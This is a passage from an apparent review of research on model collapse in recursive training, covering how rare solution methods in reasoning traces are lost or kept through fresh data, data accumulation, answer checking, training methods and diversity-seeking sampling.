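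Dohmatob and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network trained to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare, and the network learned them in bursts, much like separate skills. A successor trained only on the network's output failed to learn some divisors that a network trained on real data had learned. They also fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia text and then on its own output, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 and discarding unlikely tokens. The first generated dataset was still useful for training, but the second was much less so.

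### What fresh data can preserve

Fresh data means examples drawn from the real distribution and not from a model. Suppose a fraction f of every round's training data is fresh, and the model's output contains a rare case at c times its share in the training data. Then

next share = f × p + (1 − f) × c × current share

where p is the case's real share. The share stops changing when both sides agree, which gives

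final share = fp / [1 − (1 − f)c]

If f is 0.2 and c is 0.4, the case's final share of the training mixture is 0.2p / 0.68, or about 29 percent of its original share. In the output of a model trained on this mixture, the case falls to about 12 percent of its original share.

When a developer samples at a temperature below 1, c falls as the case becomes rarer, so assuming a constant c slightly underestimates the loss. A method that starts at 10 percent would settle at 2.4 percent of the training data if the developer sampled whole solutions at temperature 0.7 and kept 20 percent fresh data. Assuming a constant c of 0.4 gives 2.9 percent.

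*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves a similar result for image generators that turn random noise into pictures step by step. With a fixed fresh fraction, repeated training converges on a single distribution that always differs from the real one. Finer details have a smaller c in the formula above, so they lose the most.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) sounds more pessimistic because it shows that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the model-written share shrinks towards zero. The formula is consistent with this, since the final share is below p whenever c and f are both less than 1. But collapse in this sense includes both a 2 percent loss and a 98 percent loss, and the difference matters a great deal to a developer.

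Small amounts of real data helped in the early experiments. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round. Dohmatob and colleagues greatly reduced the damage to Llama 2 by mixing in 2 percent real data. Their theory predicts that a model trained on such a mixture can eventually learn the tail, but needs about 50 times as many examples as it would with only real data.

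Gilestro makes the stronger claim that diversity depends on the number of fresh examples rather than their fraction of the dataset. If each round adds m fresh examples to a much larger number of samples from a model that copies its training data exactly, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its value in real data. One fresh example per round preserves about two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95 percent, whatever the size of the dataset.

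This does not hold for biased sampling. When f is tiny, the final share in the earlier formula is about fp/(1 − c), so it shrinks in proportion to f. Ten fresh examples in a dataset of a million would preserve almost nothing of a rare case. In Gilestro's experiments, an image generator that favoured common outputs needed about 10 percent real data, compared with 5 percent for the exact copier. Without real data, the generator's output shrank from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds.

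Even if a model copies its training data exactly, keeping 95 percent of the diversity doesn't guarantee that a particular rare case survives, because common items dominate the diversity measure H. If a case makes up a fraction p of the data, the chance that it appears at least once among m fresh examples is about 1 − e^(−mp). For a case that makes up one in 10,000, a developer needs 10,000 fresh examples per round for only a 63 percent chance of including it.

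The same number of fresh examples can preserve more of a topic's rare items if they all come from that topic. In a simulation with 1,000 items divided into ten topics, Gilestro either spread the fresh examples over all the topics or concentrated them on one. Concentrating them preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them preserved 7 percent. However, choosing only the rarest cases may not help. In the model that Dohmatob and colleagues studied, real data from just beyond the cut-off restores normal learning, but data from much further out leaves a gap and does not restore it.

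In distillation, the problems can come from people even when a model writes the solutions. A developer who returns to the same human-written problems each round gets another chance to include the rare ones. This does not help preserve rare solution methods unless people also supply solutions.

### Keeping old data instead of replacing it

In many early experiments, each model trained only on its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers also keep the old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the current model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers either replaced the previous data with it or added it to them.

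Test error rose round after round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Adding stories also made the datasets larger, so the team tried replacing the data with ever larger amounts of generated text. Error still rose, though more slowly, so size alone does not explain the benefit of keeping the old data. Oddly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories that served as real data.

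Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a series of linear regressions, each fitted to labels from the one before. Every round introduces a fresh random error. If the new data replaces the old, these errors simply add up, and after n rounds the expected squared error is n times that of the first round. If the data accumulates, the batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the total. It therefore shifts the fit by about 1/i as much and adds about 1/i² to the squared error. The sum

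1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many rounds follow.

A model can lose rare features even when its average error stays bounded. The team ran the same comparison with image generators trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

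A rare solution method could suffer in the same way. Suppose each round adds a batch as large as the original dataset, and the model that writes it has trained on everything so far. With t batches in the pool and the same c as before,

next share = current share × (t + c) / (t + 1)

The table compares the three policies for c = 0.4. Each figure is the percentage of the case's original share that remains in the training data.

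| Rounds of generated data | Replace everything | Accumulate | Replace, with 20% fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 52 |
| 2 | 16 | 56 | 37 |
| 3 | 6 | 48 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 38 | 30 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 28 | 29 |

Accumulation preserves rare cases far better than replacement and, for the first few rounds, better than using 20 percent fresh data. But without new human examples, the share of rare cases keeps falling, to about 7 percent of its original value after 99 rounds. The original examples stay in the pool, so a developer who notices the decline can give them more weight.

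Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, found another limit to accumulation. They studied statistical methods that select the relevant variables from thousands of candidates and then fit a model to those. When models supplied the labels round after round, the selection step began to drop relevant variables, which the later fit could not recover. Accumulating data avoids this only if the combined labels still rank the relevant variables above the others, because more data makes the estimated ranking more precise but can't correct a wrong one.

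### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three concern average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. Under the others, collapse means that

- variety shrinks towards nothing
- whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together
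- the tail disappears
- models produce things that do not occur in the real distribution
- more data stops improving models at the usual rate.

Researchers define collapse in so many ways that they can disagree about whether the same graph shows it. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

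A single paper can also mix definitions. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each round fits a bell curve to samples from the previous round's curve, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The tails also vanish in this example, but Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the curve's centre drifts away from the original, not because the tails vanish.

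Their main objection is that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic assumptions. In practice, new text is added to the existing internet text rather than replacing it after each model is trained. Total collapse would also be extremely slow. For an exact copier, the expected number of rounds until only one item remains is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

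This is a good argument against predictions that future models will become useless, but a much weaker argument that rare cases are safe, because the tail can shrink long before total failure. Schaeffer and colleagues agree and forecast that real tail data will be lost, though they do not know how much or how quickly. They also note that the comparisons of replacement and accumulation had dealt with average error and had not been extended to the other definitions.

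Their assumptions also describe pre-training on web text. A fine-tuning dataset can consist entirely of model-written solutions, as Nemotron-Math does, which is closer to the replacement experiments. But a few rounds may do little visible damage. Shabgahi and colleagues had each new model rewrite all the earlier data, added a fixed amount of human text every time, and did not reliably see collapse in fewer than six stages. However, they measured collapse by scores on general benchmarks, which could easily miss the loss of a rare case.

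*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining model collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models. Developers can't afford to repeat the whole process many times, so an average over repetitions is of little use to them. The exact copier supports this definition, because most individual sequences have lost a one-in-a-thousand case after ten rounds even though its average share across sequences never changes.

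For reasoning data, the disappearance of the tail is the most useful of the eight definitions if researchers report how much of the tail disappears and after how many rounds.

### A category that survives without its typical members

Much of the theory describes the long run, but a developer may want to know the risk after six rounds of training. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, developed a way to forecast that risk without running every round for every possible setting.

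In the experiments, each model trains on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are fresh and the previous model generates the rest. The researchers add random noise to some of the generated examples before training. They distinguish a rare category from its core, meaning its most typical members. A sequence of models fails if the core's share of the final model's output is less than half its real share.

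The forecast works as follows:

1. Run a few short sequences to collect examples of what the models produce.
2. Use these to build many training sets with different numbers of rare examples. Train a new model on each for a single round, and record how often it produces the category and its core.
3. From those rates, calculate the probability of every possible number of rare examples in the next training set. This step is exact, because the total is the sum of independent random counts from the fresh data, the unaltered output and the noisy output.
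4. Repeat the calculation for six rounds and add up the chances of failure.

In symbols,

risk = μ P₀P₁ … P₅ h

Here μ lists the probabilities of the possible starting counts, each P is a table of the probabilities of moving from one count to another, and h gives the probability of failure for each final count. The saving comes from reusing the single-round models across many settings.

Zhang and colleagues made their forecasts before running full sequences to test them. They tested ten kinds of generator on simple two-dimensional data. For nine of them, forecasts of the core's risk were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a common fast sampling procedure, the forecast was off by 16.4 points. Each round, more of this generator's output fell away from the real examples, so its later models behaved differently from the single-round models used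 for the forecast. Shortening the sampling procedure removed most of this drift and cut the error to 4.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues mixed T-shirts and bags from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories. Bags made up 20 percent of the mix. A separate classifier decided which generated pictures were bags, and the core was the bags it scored at least as highly as the median real bag. Each round used 72 fresh pictures and 56 generated by the previous model.

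After six rounds with noise added to the generated pictures, the classifier still labelled more than 20 percent of the final model's output as bags. But the share of typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its reference value, compared with 82 percent without the noise.

The noise made the classifier mistake some T-shirts for bags, which raised the share of bags among the returned pictures by an average of 2.3 percentage points per round. It also made typical bags less typical, which lowered the share of typical bags by 3.7 points, a loss that counting all bags would not have revealed.

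The forecast risk of failure in this setting was 34.6 percent, and 35.4 percent of the test sequences failed. The forecast was only 21 percent under the assumption that each model copies the proportions in its training data.

The training sets were tiny and the researchers added the noise on purpose, so these percentages are weak evidence about language models. But the measurement problem could easily arise with reasoning traces. Suppose a developer uses a classifier to count symmetry arguments in each new dataset. If more and more ordinary calculations mention symmetry in passing, the count could hold steady while real symmetry arguments disappear. To notice this, the developer would have to track the clearest examples separately or read a sample of the traces.

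## Whether collapse occurs when reasoning traces are checked

The theory of model collapse mostly describes models trained on the unchecked output of a similar earlier model. Developers who distil reasoning traces, however, often stop after one round, use a teacher stronger than the student, use problems written by people and check the answers. Each of these choices protects against some losses but not others.

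### How distillation differs from the theory

If a developer distils only once, small losses can't build up over many rounds, but a single round can still remove a lot. For example, a low sampling temperature can cut a rare method's share by more than half. Developers can also easily undercount the rounds, because the teacher may have learned from another model's traces.

A stronger teacher supplies knowledge the student lacked, so the student can improve even if its training data is narrower than human work. The developer can also replace the teacher with a newer model instead of using the last student as the next teacher, so the student's omissions don't pass directly into the next dataset. The new teacher may have the same omissions, though, since all four models Yang and colleagues tested missed some of the same human methods.

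When every round uses human-written problems, a rare problem that was lost because one teacher failed to solve it can return when a later teacher succeeds. Using these problems does not protect rare methods, because a problem statement rarely specifies how to solve the problem.

Checking the answers stops wrong ones from accumulating. But it lets through flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it leaves fewer examples of the problems and methods on which the teacher model often fails.

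### What a checker can preserve

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a checker has to be. In their theory, a model gives real inputs one of two labels and gets a fraction p of them wrong. A checker keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the labels that pass becomes perfectly accurate if

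p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the opposite of the truth if p is above that threshold. At the threshold, the checker lets through equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. Suppose a model gets 200 of 300 labels wrong, and the checker keeps 90 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The student then trains on 90 correct labels and 60 wrong ones, and learns the truth. This checker would be good enough for any model that gets less than 75 percent of its labels wrong.

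Feng and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices from 200,000 examples. Its first answer was accurate to within 1 percent for 20.2 percent of matrices. When a search kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 percent of matrices, but the candidate with the highest probability was accurate for only 19.2 percent. The network could therefore produce many good answers that it did not rank as the most probable. A successor trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original network, but training on only the accurate answers nearly doubled accuracy.

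This is good evidence that a checker can prevent accuracy from falling, at least for one round. It is not evidence about whether solution methods are lost, because each matrix has only one correct set of eigenvalues and the network outputs no intermediate steps.

A stronger model can be a worse checker than a weaker one. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues found that using the more accurate Llama 3 to select Llama 2's summaries gave results similar to selecting at random. Letting Llama 2 select its own summaries worked better, which they attribute partly to its tendency to select examples that are easy to learn. A developer who selected reasoning traces this way might raise average accuracy while losing hard cases.

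Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds of checking and retraining. Their theory covers linear regression with a checker that accepts data points close enough to its prior beliefs. Each round pulls the model towards the centre of those beliefs. The model keeps improving if the beliefs are correct on average, but if they are slightly off, it improves at first and then levels off or gets worse.

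Yi and colleagues confirmed this in a 60-round simulation, then tried image generation. Starting from a generator trained on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, they ran 40 rounds and kept the most realistic tenth of the generated pictures for each digit. The final pictures were nearly as good, on a standard measure of quality and variety, as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. Without the checker, quality collapsed. The separate quota for each digit kept the digits that were easiest to generate from dominating. Even with quotas, the researchers think the checker rejected too many pictures of the harder kinds. Their only language test, 15 rounds of news summaries, measured quality but not variety.

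For a mathematics problem, the checker usually has only the correct final answer to compare against. Repeated checking can therefore keep a model's answers correct, but it does not identify which methods are missing.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved what repeated selection converges to. In their theory, a user picks one of several outputs, favouring those with a higher reward r, and the next model trains on the picks. With many outputs to choose from,

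new share = current share × eʳ / (average of eʳ over all outputs)

After enough rounds of selection, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions relative to one another as at the start. Selection by itself therefore does not favour one correct solution over another if both earn the same reward. It also can't restore a method that the generator never produces, because an output with a share of zero stays at zero.

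This second result is more reassuring for individual traces than for methods. Suppose a second method has a 10 percent share and half the main method's accuracy. One round of filtering then cuts its share to about 5 percent. If the next model only repeats the correct traces it has seen, the share stays there. But if it applies both methods to new problems with the same accuracy as before, the ratio of the second method to the main one halves again in every round, and the second method's share falls to 2.7 percent and then 1.4 percent. A real student model is probably somewhere in between, since training on correct traces should make it more accurate with both methods.

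### Distributional Creative Reasoning

A newer theory tries to explain why training on correctness concentrates probability on a few solutions even when all of them are right. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) treat all possible traces for a problem as competitors for a fixed amount of probability. They call the framework Distributional Creative Reasoning. A trace gains probability if its score is above the average:

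rate of change of p = p × (score − average score)

For two correct traces a and b, it follows that

rate of change of log(pₐ/p_b) = scoreₐ − score_b − ε log(pₐ/p_b)

where ε is the strength of an optional bonus for spreading probability out. If ε is close to zero, everything depends on how the training method scores two traces that are both correct. The theory covers three methods. STaR repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method that Lee and colleagues used. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of solutions, one of which it should prefer. In the table, ρ is the total probability of all correct traces.

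| Training method | Score of a minus score of b | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | (pₐ − p_b)/ρ | The commonest correct trace takes over |
| GRPO | 0 | Shares drift by chance until few traces remain |
| DPO | Positive if a is rarer | Correct traces become equally likely |

The drift under GRPO works like the chance losses in repeated copying. Every correct solution earns the same reward, but each batch happens to contain more of some solutions than of others, and nothing corrects the imbalance. In theory, DPO avoids this and gives every correct trace an equal share, but a method with more traces still gets more of the probability. If the correct traces are ten wordings of halving and one of adding, halving gets ten elevenths.

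The prediction for STaR conflicts with Ferbach and colleagues' proof that equally good outputs keep their proportions. The two differ because the STaR formula gives common traces a higher score, on top of the advantage they get from appearing more often in the training data. If every trace is already correct, the filter removes nothing, and a student that fits its data exactly would keep all the shares the same on average, but in the formula more common traces still gain. So the formula is a poor description of answer filtering followed by well-fitted training. Real students may still concentrate on common solutions for other reasons, such as the overconfidence that Nguyen and colleagues found.

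Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the theory only in simulation, with 12 artificial traces. Eight were correct and belonged to three groups that represented strategies. STaR settled on a single trace almost immediately. GRPO typically took about 4,700 steps to do so with batches of 16, and had not done so after 5,000 steps with batches of 64. DPO spread probability evenly over the strategies. These results show that the equations behave as predicted, but provide little evidence about whether they describe language models.

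Some evidence on reinforcement learning comes from real models. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found that reinforcement learning reduced coverage of solution families by up to 67 percent. Coverage halved even on problems that the model could solve throughout training. When the researchers supplied the opening of a solution from a neglected family, the completion rate rose from 1.8 to 21.2 percent in one setup, so many of the missing solutions were suppressed rather than lost. A model given only supervised fine-tuning kept more than twice as much coverage.

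Chance drift could cause such a loss, but so could a simpler process in which training favours the methods that succeed most often. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes a similar loss for whole problems, in which models lost more solvable questions than they gained while single-sample accuracy rose. According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), it is unresolved whether the uncertainty that this kind of training removes consists of errors, redundant versions of the same solution or distinct correct strategies.

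As a remedy, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a penalty for giving probability to correct traces that resemble one another:

penalty = β × Σ k(a, b) pₐ p_b

The sum runs over pairs of correct traces, k measures their similarity and β sets the strength of the penalty. If k is 1 within a method and 0 between methods, two methods with equal shares incur half the penalty of a single method. They proved that this penalty, combined with a bonus for spread, leads to one stable mixture of solutions. In the simulation, k came from the known strategy groups. A developer would have to get k from a model or a text score, and when Lee and colleagues used a model judge as a reward, fewer methods remained than after ordinary training.

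### Repeating the cycle on reasoning data

No published study appears to have tracked distinct solution methods over several generations of models, with each student becoming the next teacher. Zhou and Li counted families of solutions, but only during the training of a single model. The experiments that cover several generations have measured the range of problems a model solves, the wording of its solutions or the topics of the problems it writes.

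The most detailed evidence on problems comes from Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. Each model was its own teacher, which is closer to the setup in collapse theory than ordinary distillation is. They ran four rounds of training with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on problems from GSM8K, MATH and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions). The first round used human solutions. In each later round, the latest model attempted every problem eight times, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the correct solutions.

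If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, the next model gets no example of how to solve it. Ding and colleagues found that the generated data contained a smaller share of difficult MATH problems than the original data, and that its solutions were shorter and more predictable. They report that the imbalance grows from round to round, but this comparison does not show by how much.

Accuracy rose most in the first round and stopped rising after the third. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the models did worse than when trained on human solutions alone. Adding a human solution for every problem the model had failed improved results regardless of the number of attempts, which suggests that the missing problems were part of the cause.

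Ding and colleagues then tried to recover these problems without simply copying in the human solutions. They picked out problems that the model solved less than half the time and gave it up to eight more attempts with one of four kinds of help:

- the correct answer
- the full human solution
- feedback on its failed attempt from a 70-billion-parameter model
- the first steps of the human solution, with more steps added after further failures.

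They compared this guided self-improvement with brute force, which gave the model up to 64 or 128 extra attempts and no help. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B, with accuracy averaged over the three datasets used in training.

| Training data | Attempts | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | – | – | 37.3% |
| Eight attempts, no help | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
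| Brute force, up to 64 | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Brute force, up to 128 | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Correct answer given | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Human solution given | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Feedback given | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
| First steps given | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Giving the first steps took about a quarter as many attempts as the larger brute-force run and led to higher accuracy. This count includes only attempts at problems, not the larger model's feedback.

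Accuracy mostly rose with problem coverage, but it was not highest where coverage was widest. Models that saw the whole human solution tended to skip steps, which may have made their traces worse for training. Models given partial solutions had to work out more of the solution themselves. Ding and colleagues suggest that this also produced more varied reasoning, but the table measures problem coverage, not the variety of methods.

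In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tracked the variety of solutions over six rounds. They trained Mistral-7B for GSM8K or MATH on pairs of its own solutions, one correct and one incorrect, combining DPO with the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct solution. Over the rounds, accuracy rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH, while variety in wording and embeddings kept falling. Pass@50 stayed about the same.

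This fall counts against the prediction that DPO makes correct traces equally likely, although the added fine-tuning loss could explain it. Variety among correct solutions fell most on easy problems, by 43.8 percent on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale compared with 19.7 percent on the hardest. A checked loop can therefore lose some hard problems entirely and also make solutions to easy problems more alike.

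DIVE changes how the training pairs are chosen. It keeps solutions from all earlier rounds, discards outliers that are likely to be poor, then repeatedly adds whichever solution makes the selection most varied. The table compares the best round of each loop, with 50 samples per problem in each round. The variety scores cover only correct solutions.

| Measure | GSM8K, plain loop | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, plain loop | MATH, DIVE |
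|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety in wording | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Embedding distance | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

The added variety did not raise pass@50, which fell by two points on MATH. Much of that variety may have been superficial, since DIVE selects for the same two scores that appear in the table. The number of distinct chains of equations on GSM8K, which is the closest measure to a count of solution methods, though a rough one, also rose.

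Keeping solutions from earlier rounds helped more than sampling more new ones. Qin and colleagues built pools of equal size either by saving ten solutions from every round or by sampling more solutions each round. The pools of saved solutions required 60 samples per problem in total instead of 210 and led to more varied output. Variety lost in an early round is apparently hard to recover by sampling more from a later model.

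*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) covers only one generation of training despite its title, because no student became a teacher. Two DeepSeek-V4 models wrote all the traces in advance, and three students of 3 to 4 billion parameters trained on selections from them for 200 epochs. Before each epoch, the researchers measured how uncertain the student was about each question and subtracted the uncertainty of two larger models. Questions with a bigger difference were more likely to enter the next selection, and some appeared a second time with only the answer.

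Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, was 57.2 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for ordinary distillation. Random selection with the same added answers reached 55.1 percent, so most of the gain did not come from choosing questions by uncertainty. Goncharov and colleagues measured accuracy but not variety, so their experiment does not test collapse. Their selection rule could even neglect some rare cases, because it never selects a question on which the larger models are as uncertain as the student.

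The protection that human-written problems give disappears when models write the problems too. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) ran four rounds of R-Zero, an existing system in which one model writes mathematics problems and another learns to solve them. Both started as the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The system had no reference answers, so it treated the solver's majority answer as correct.

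Mishra measured the range of problems by using embeddings to divide the MATH training problems into 128 clusters, which roughly correspond to topics. The original model wrote problems in 89 of them, but in only 65 after R-Zero's training. The share of problems in the ten largest clusters grew from 61 to 80 percent. One of these contained 951 problems, almost all about finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. The narrowing was hardly visible in benchmark scores, since the solver's accuracy rose over the same training on six of seven benchmarks, including from 68.2 to 79.6 percent on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

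Mishra's alternative, Prism, rewards problems from neglected clusters:

reward = g × [1 + 5 exp(−n/m)]

In this formula, n is a running count of problems in the cluster, m is the average count over all clusters, and g depends on how often the solver's attempts agree with its majority answer. A problem from an unvisited cluster receives about twice the reward of an equally suitable one from a cluster with an average count. Prism also starts each new problem writer from the latest solver. Its problems covered 107 clusters and it raised accuracy on the MATH subset to 81.0 percent, so variety and accuracy increased together here.

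The clusters group problems by topic, so they do not show how many methods the solver used. Prism also favours rare topics more than rare levels of difficulty. The factor g is zero if fewer than half of the solver's attempts agree, so a problem that hard gets no credit, however unusual it is.

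## Generating and selecting several methods for each problem

Prism's reward widens the range of topics but doesn't encourage solving the same problem in more than one way. A developer who wants several methods per problem can prompt the teacher for them, or sample many traces and keep the ones that differ most. Both take more work than raising the sampling temperature, which is the usual shortcut.

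### What a higher temperature changes

Temperature applies equally to every token, whether it determines the method, the choice of synonym or a digit in a calculation. Only a few of the hundreds of tokens in a trace determine the method, so most of the randomness added by a higher temperature only changes the wording or causes mistakes.

Suppose a teacher starts 2 percent of its solutions to the handshake problem with adding and the rest with halving, and each solution has 100 places where a wrong token would make the answer wrong, with a 0.1 percent chance of error at each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the share that start with adding to 7 percent, but it also increases the chance of error at each place to 1 percent. Out of 1,000 solutions, the number that use adding and get the right answer grows only from 18 to 26, while the total number of correct solutions falls from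 905 to about 370. Nearly all of the correct solutions still use halving, though their wording varies more.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, measured this trade-off on 1,833 hard programming problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters attempted each problem four times. It solved 42 problems at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and 34 at 2.5, where its output had begun to degrade.

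### Asking for a method by name

RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, took their prompts from *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya's guide to problem solving. They turned it into 64 heuristics, such as drawing a figure, introducing an auxiliary quantity or solving a more general problem first. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, was both teacher and student. For each GSM8K problem and each heuristic:

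1. The model reads a description of the heuristic and four worked examples, then writes 128 candidate solutions.
2. A program discards candidates with the wrong final answer.
3. A reward model scores how well the remaining candidates follow the heuristic, and the best one enters the dataset.

This left 7,112 problems with up to 64 variants each. The team fine-tuned copies of the model on 1 to 64 variants per problem, then trained those copies with Group Relative Policy Optimization on a separate set of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

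| Variants per problem | Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.1 | 46.3 | 16.9 | 44.2 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 47.4 | 17.1 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 47.0 | 17.2 | 44.0 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 46.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 |
| 16 | 11.3 | 47.7 | 18.4 | 48.1 |
| 32 | 11.5 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 45.2 |
| 64 | 11.5 | 48.2 | 17.9 | 47.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, pass@1 was lower than the original model's with up to eight variants and barely higher with 64. A single round of STaR, which does not prompt for variety, reached 13.0 percent.

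Reinforcement learning on the original model raised pass@1 but reduced coverage, lowering pass@64 by two points. It raised both scores for the model prepared with 16 variants. With the best number of variants for each benchmark, the gain in pass@64 over ordinary reinforcement learning ranged from 2.3 points on HMMT 2025 to 6.6 on AIME 2025.

With two to eight variants, however, pass@64 ended slightly lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 32 variants did worse than 16 or 64. RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 worked best because their training compares 16 samples at a time, so each group can include most of the approaches. In a second experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and groups of eight, eight variants did best on three of four benchmarks. Group size doesn't explain why 64 variants beat 32, though. The team appears to have repeated only the sampling, not the training, so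 some of the pattern may be chance.

The Qwen results were also weaker overall. Before reinforcement learning, even the best setting lowered average pass@1 from 18.5 to 17.1 percent and pass@64 from 51.4 to 50.5 percent. Afterwards, eight variants beat ordinary reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 but had a lower pass@64 on HMMT 2025 (26.9 versus 27.6 percent).

Copies of the model that trained on more variants also saw more data, which could account for part of any gain. To rule this out, the team compared training on 463 problems with 16 variants each against training on 7,408 problems with one solution each, so both sets had 7,408 traces. After reinforcement learning, the set with fewer problems gave higher pass@k at every k, a relative gain of about 7 percent. But GSM8K problems resemble one another, so dropping 94 percent of them does little harm. It could do much more harm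 in a collection with rare kinds of problems.

### Fourteen solutions to a one-method problem

RRV and colleagues also compared their data with ordinary distillation. They sampled 16 traces per problem from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model from Alibaba, and computed a Vendi score for each dataset. The distilled traces scored 10.95 out of a possible 16, and 16 heuristic variants scored 13.81. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on its own variants had a higher pass@64 than the distilled student, with similar or better pass@1.

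The Vendi comparison is weak evidence about methods, because grade-school problems are unlikely to have 14 methods each. Lee and colleagues found three workable plans for fewer than 1 percent of them. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find her total sales. The sample solutions for three of the heuristics all add 48 and 24. The one for the heuristic named after Descartes uses an equation, M = 48/2 = 24, the one for drawing a figure labels the two months with their sales, and the one for "determination, hope, success" has an optimistic tone. Only a few sample solutions use a different calculation, such as the general rule that the total is always 1.5 times April's sales.

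The team's scoring method makes this worse because it first subtracts each problem's average embedding to remove what the solutions have in common. If the solutions share a method, this step removes much of the method and leaves mostly wording to compare. Even two variants scored 1.99 out of 2.

The student models also reproduced the tone. One student, trained on 16 variants, wrote a solution that sounded determined and hopeful to a problem about colouring an octagon, but it arrived at a probability of 5,040, when a probability cannot exceed 1.

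Such variants might still help reinforcement learning, for a reason that RRV and colleagues derive. Suppose one training step rewards or penalises a sampled token. If the model gave that token nearly all the probability, 1 − ε, then

change in probability ≈ ηAε²

where η is the size of the step and A is how much better or worse the sample did than its group. If N tokens instead share the probability equally, then

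change in probability ≈ ηA × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)

When ε is 0.01, the change is 0.0001 ηA. With two equally likely tokens, it is 0.25 ηA, which is 2,500 times as large. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one opening therefore changes little when that opening fails, while a model with several likely openings can shift to another. Nearly all the probability that a penalised token loses goes to the other likely tokens.

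That argument applies to any set of openings, including ones that differ only in style. It also doesn't guarantee that several openings survive, because probabilities that move easily can drift towards one option by chance, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict for this kind of training.

### Letting the model find the decision points

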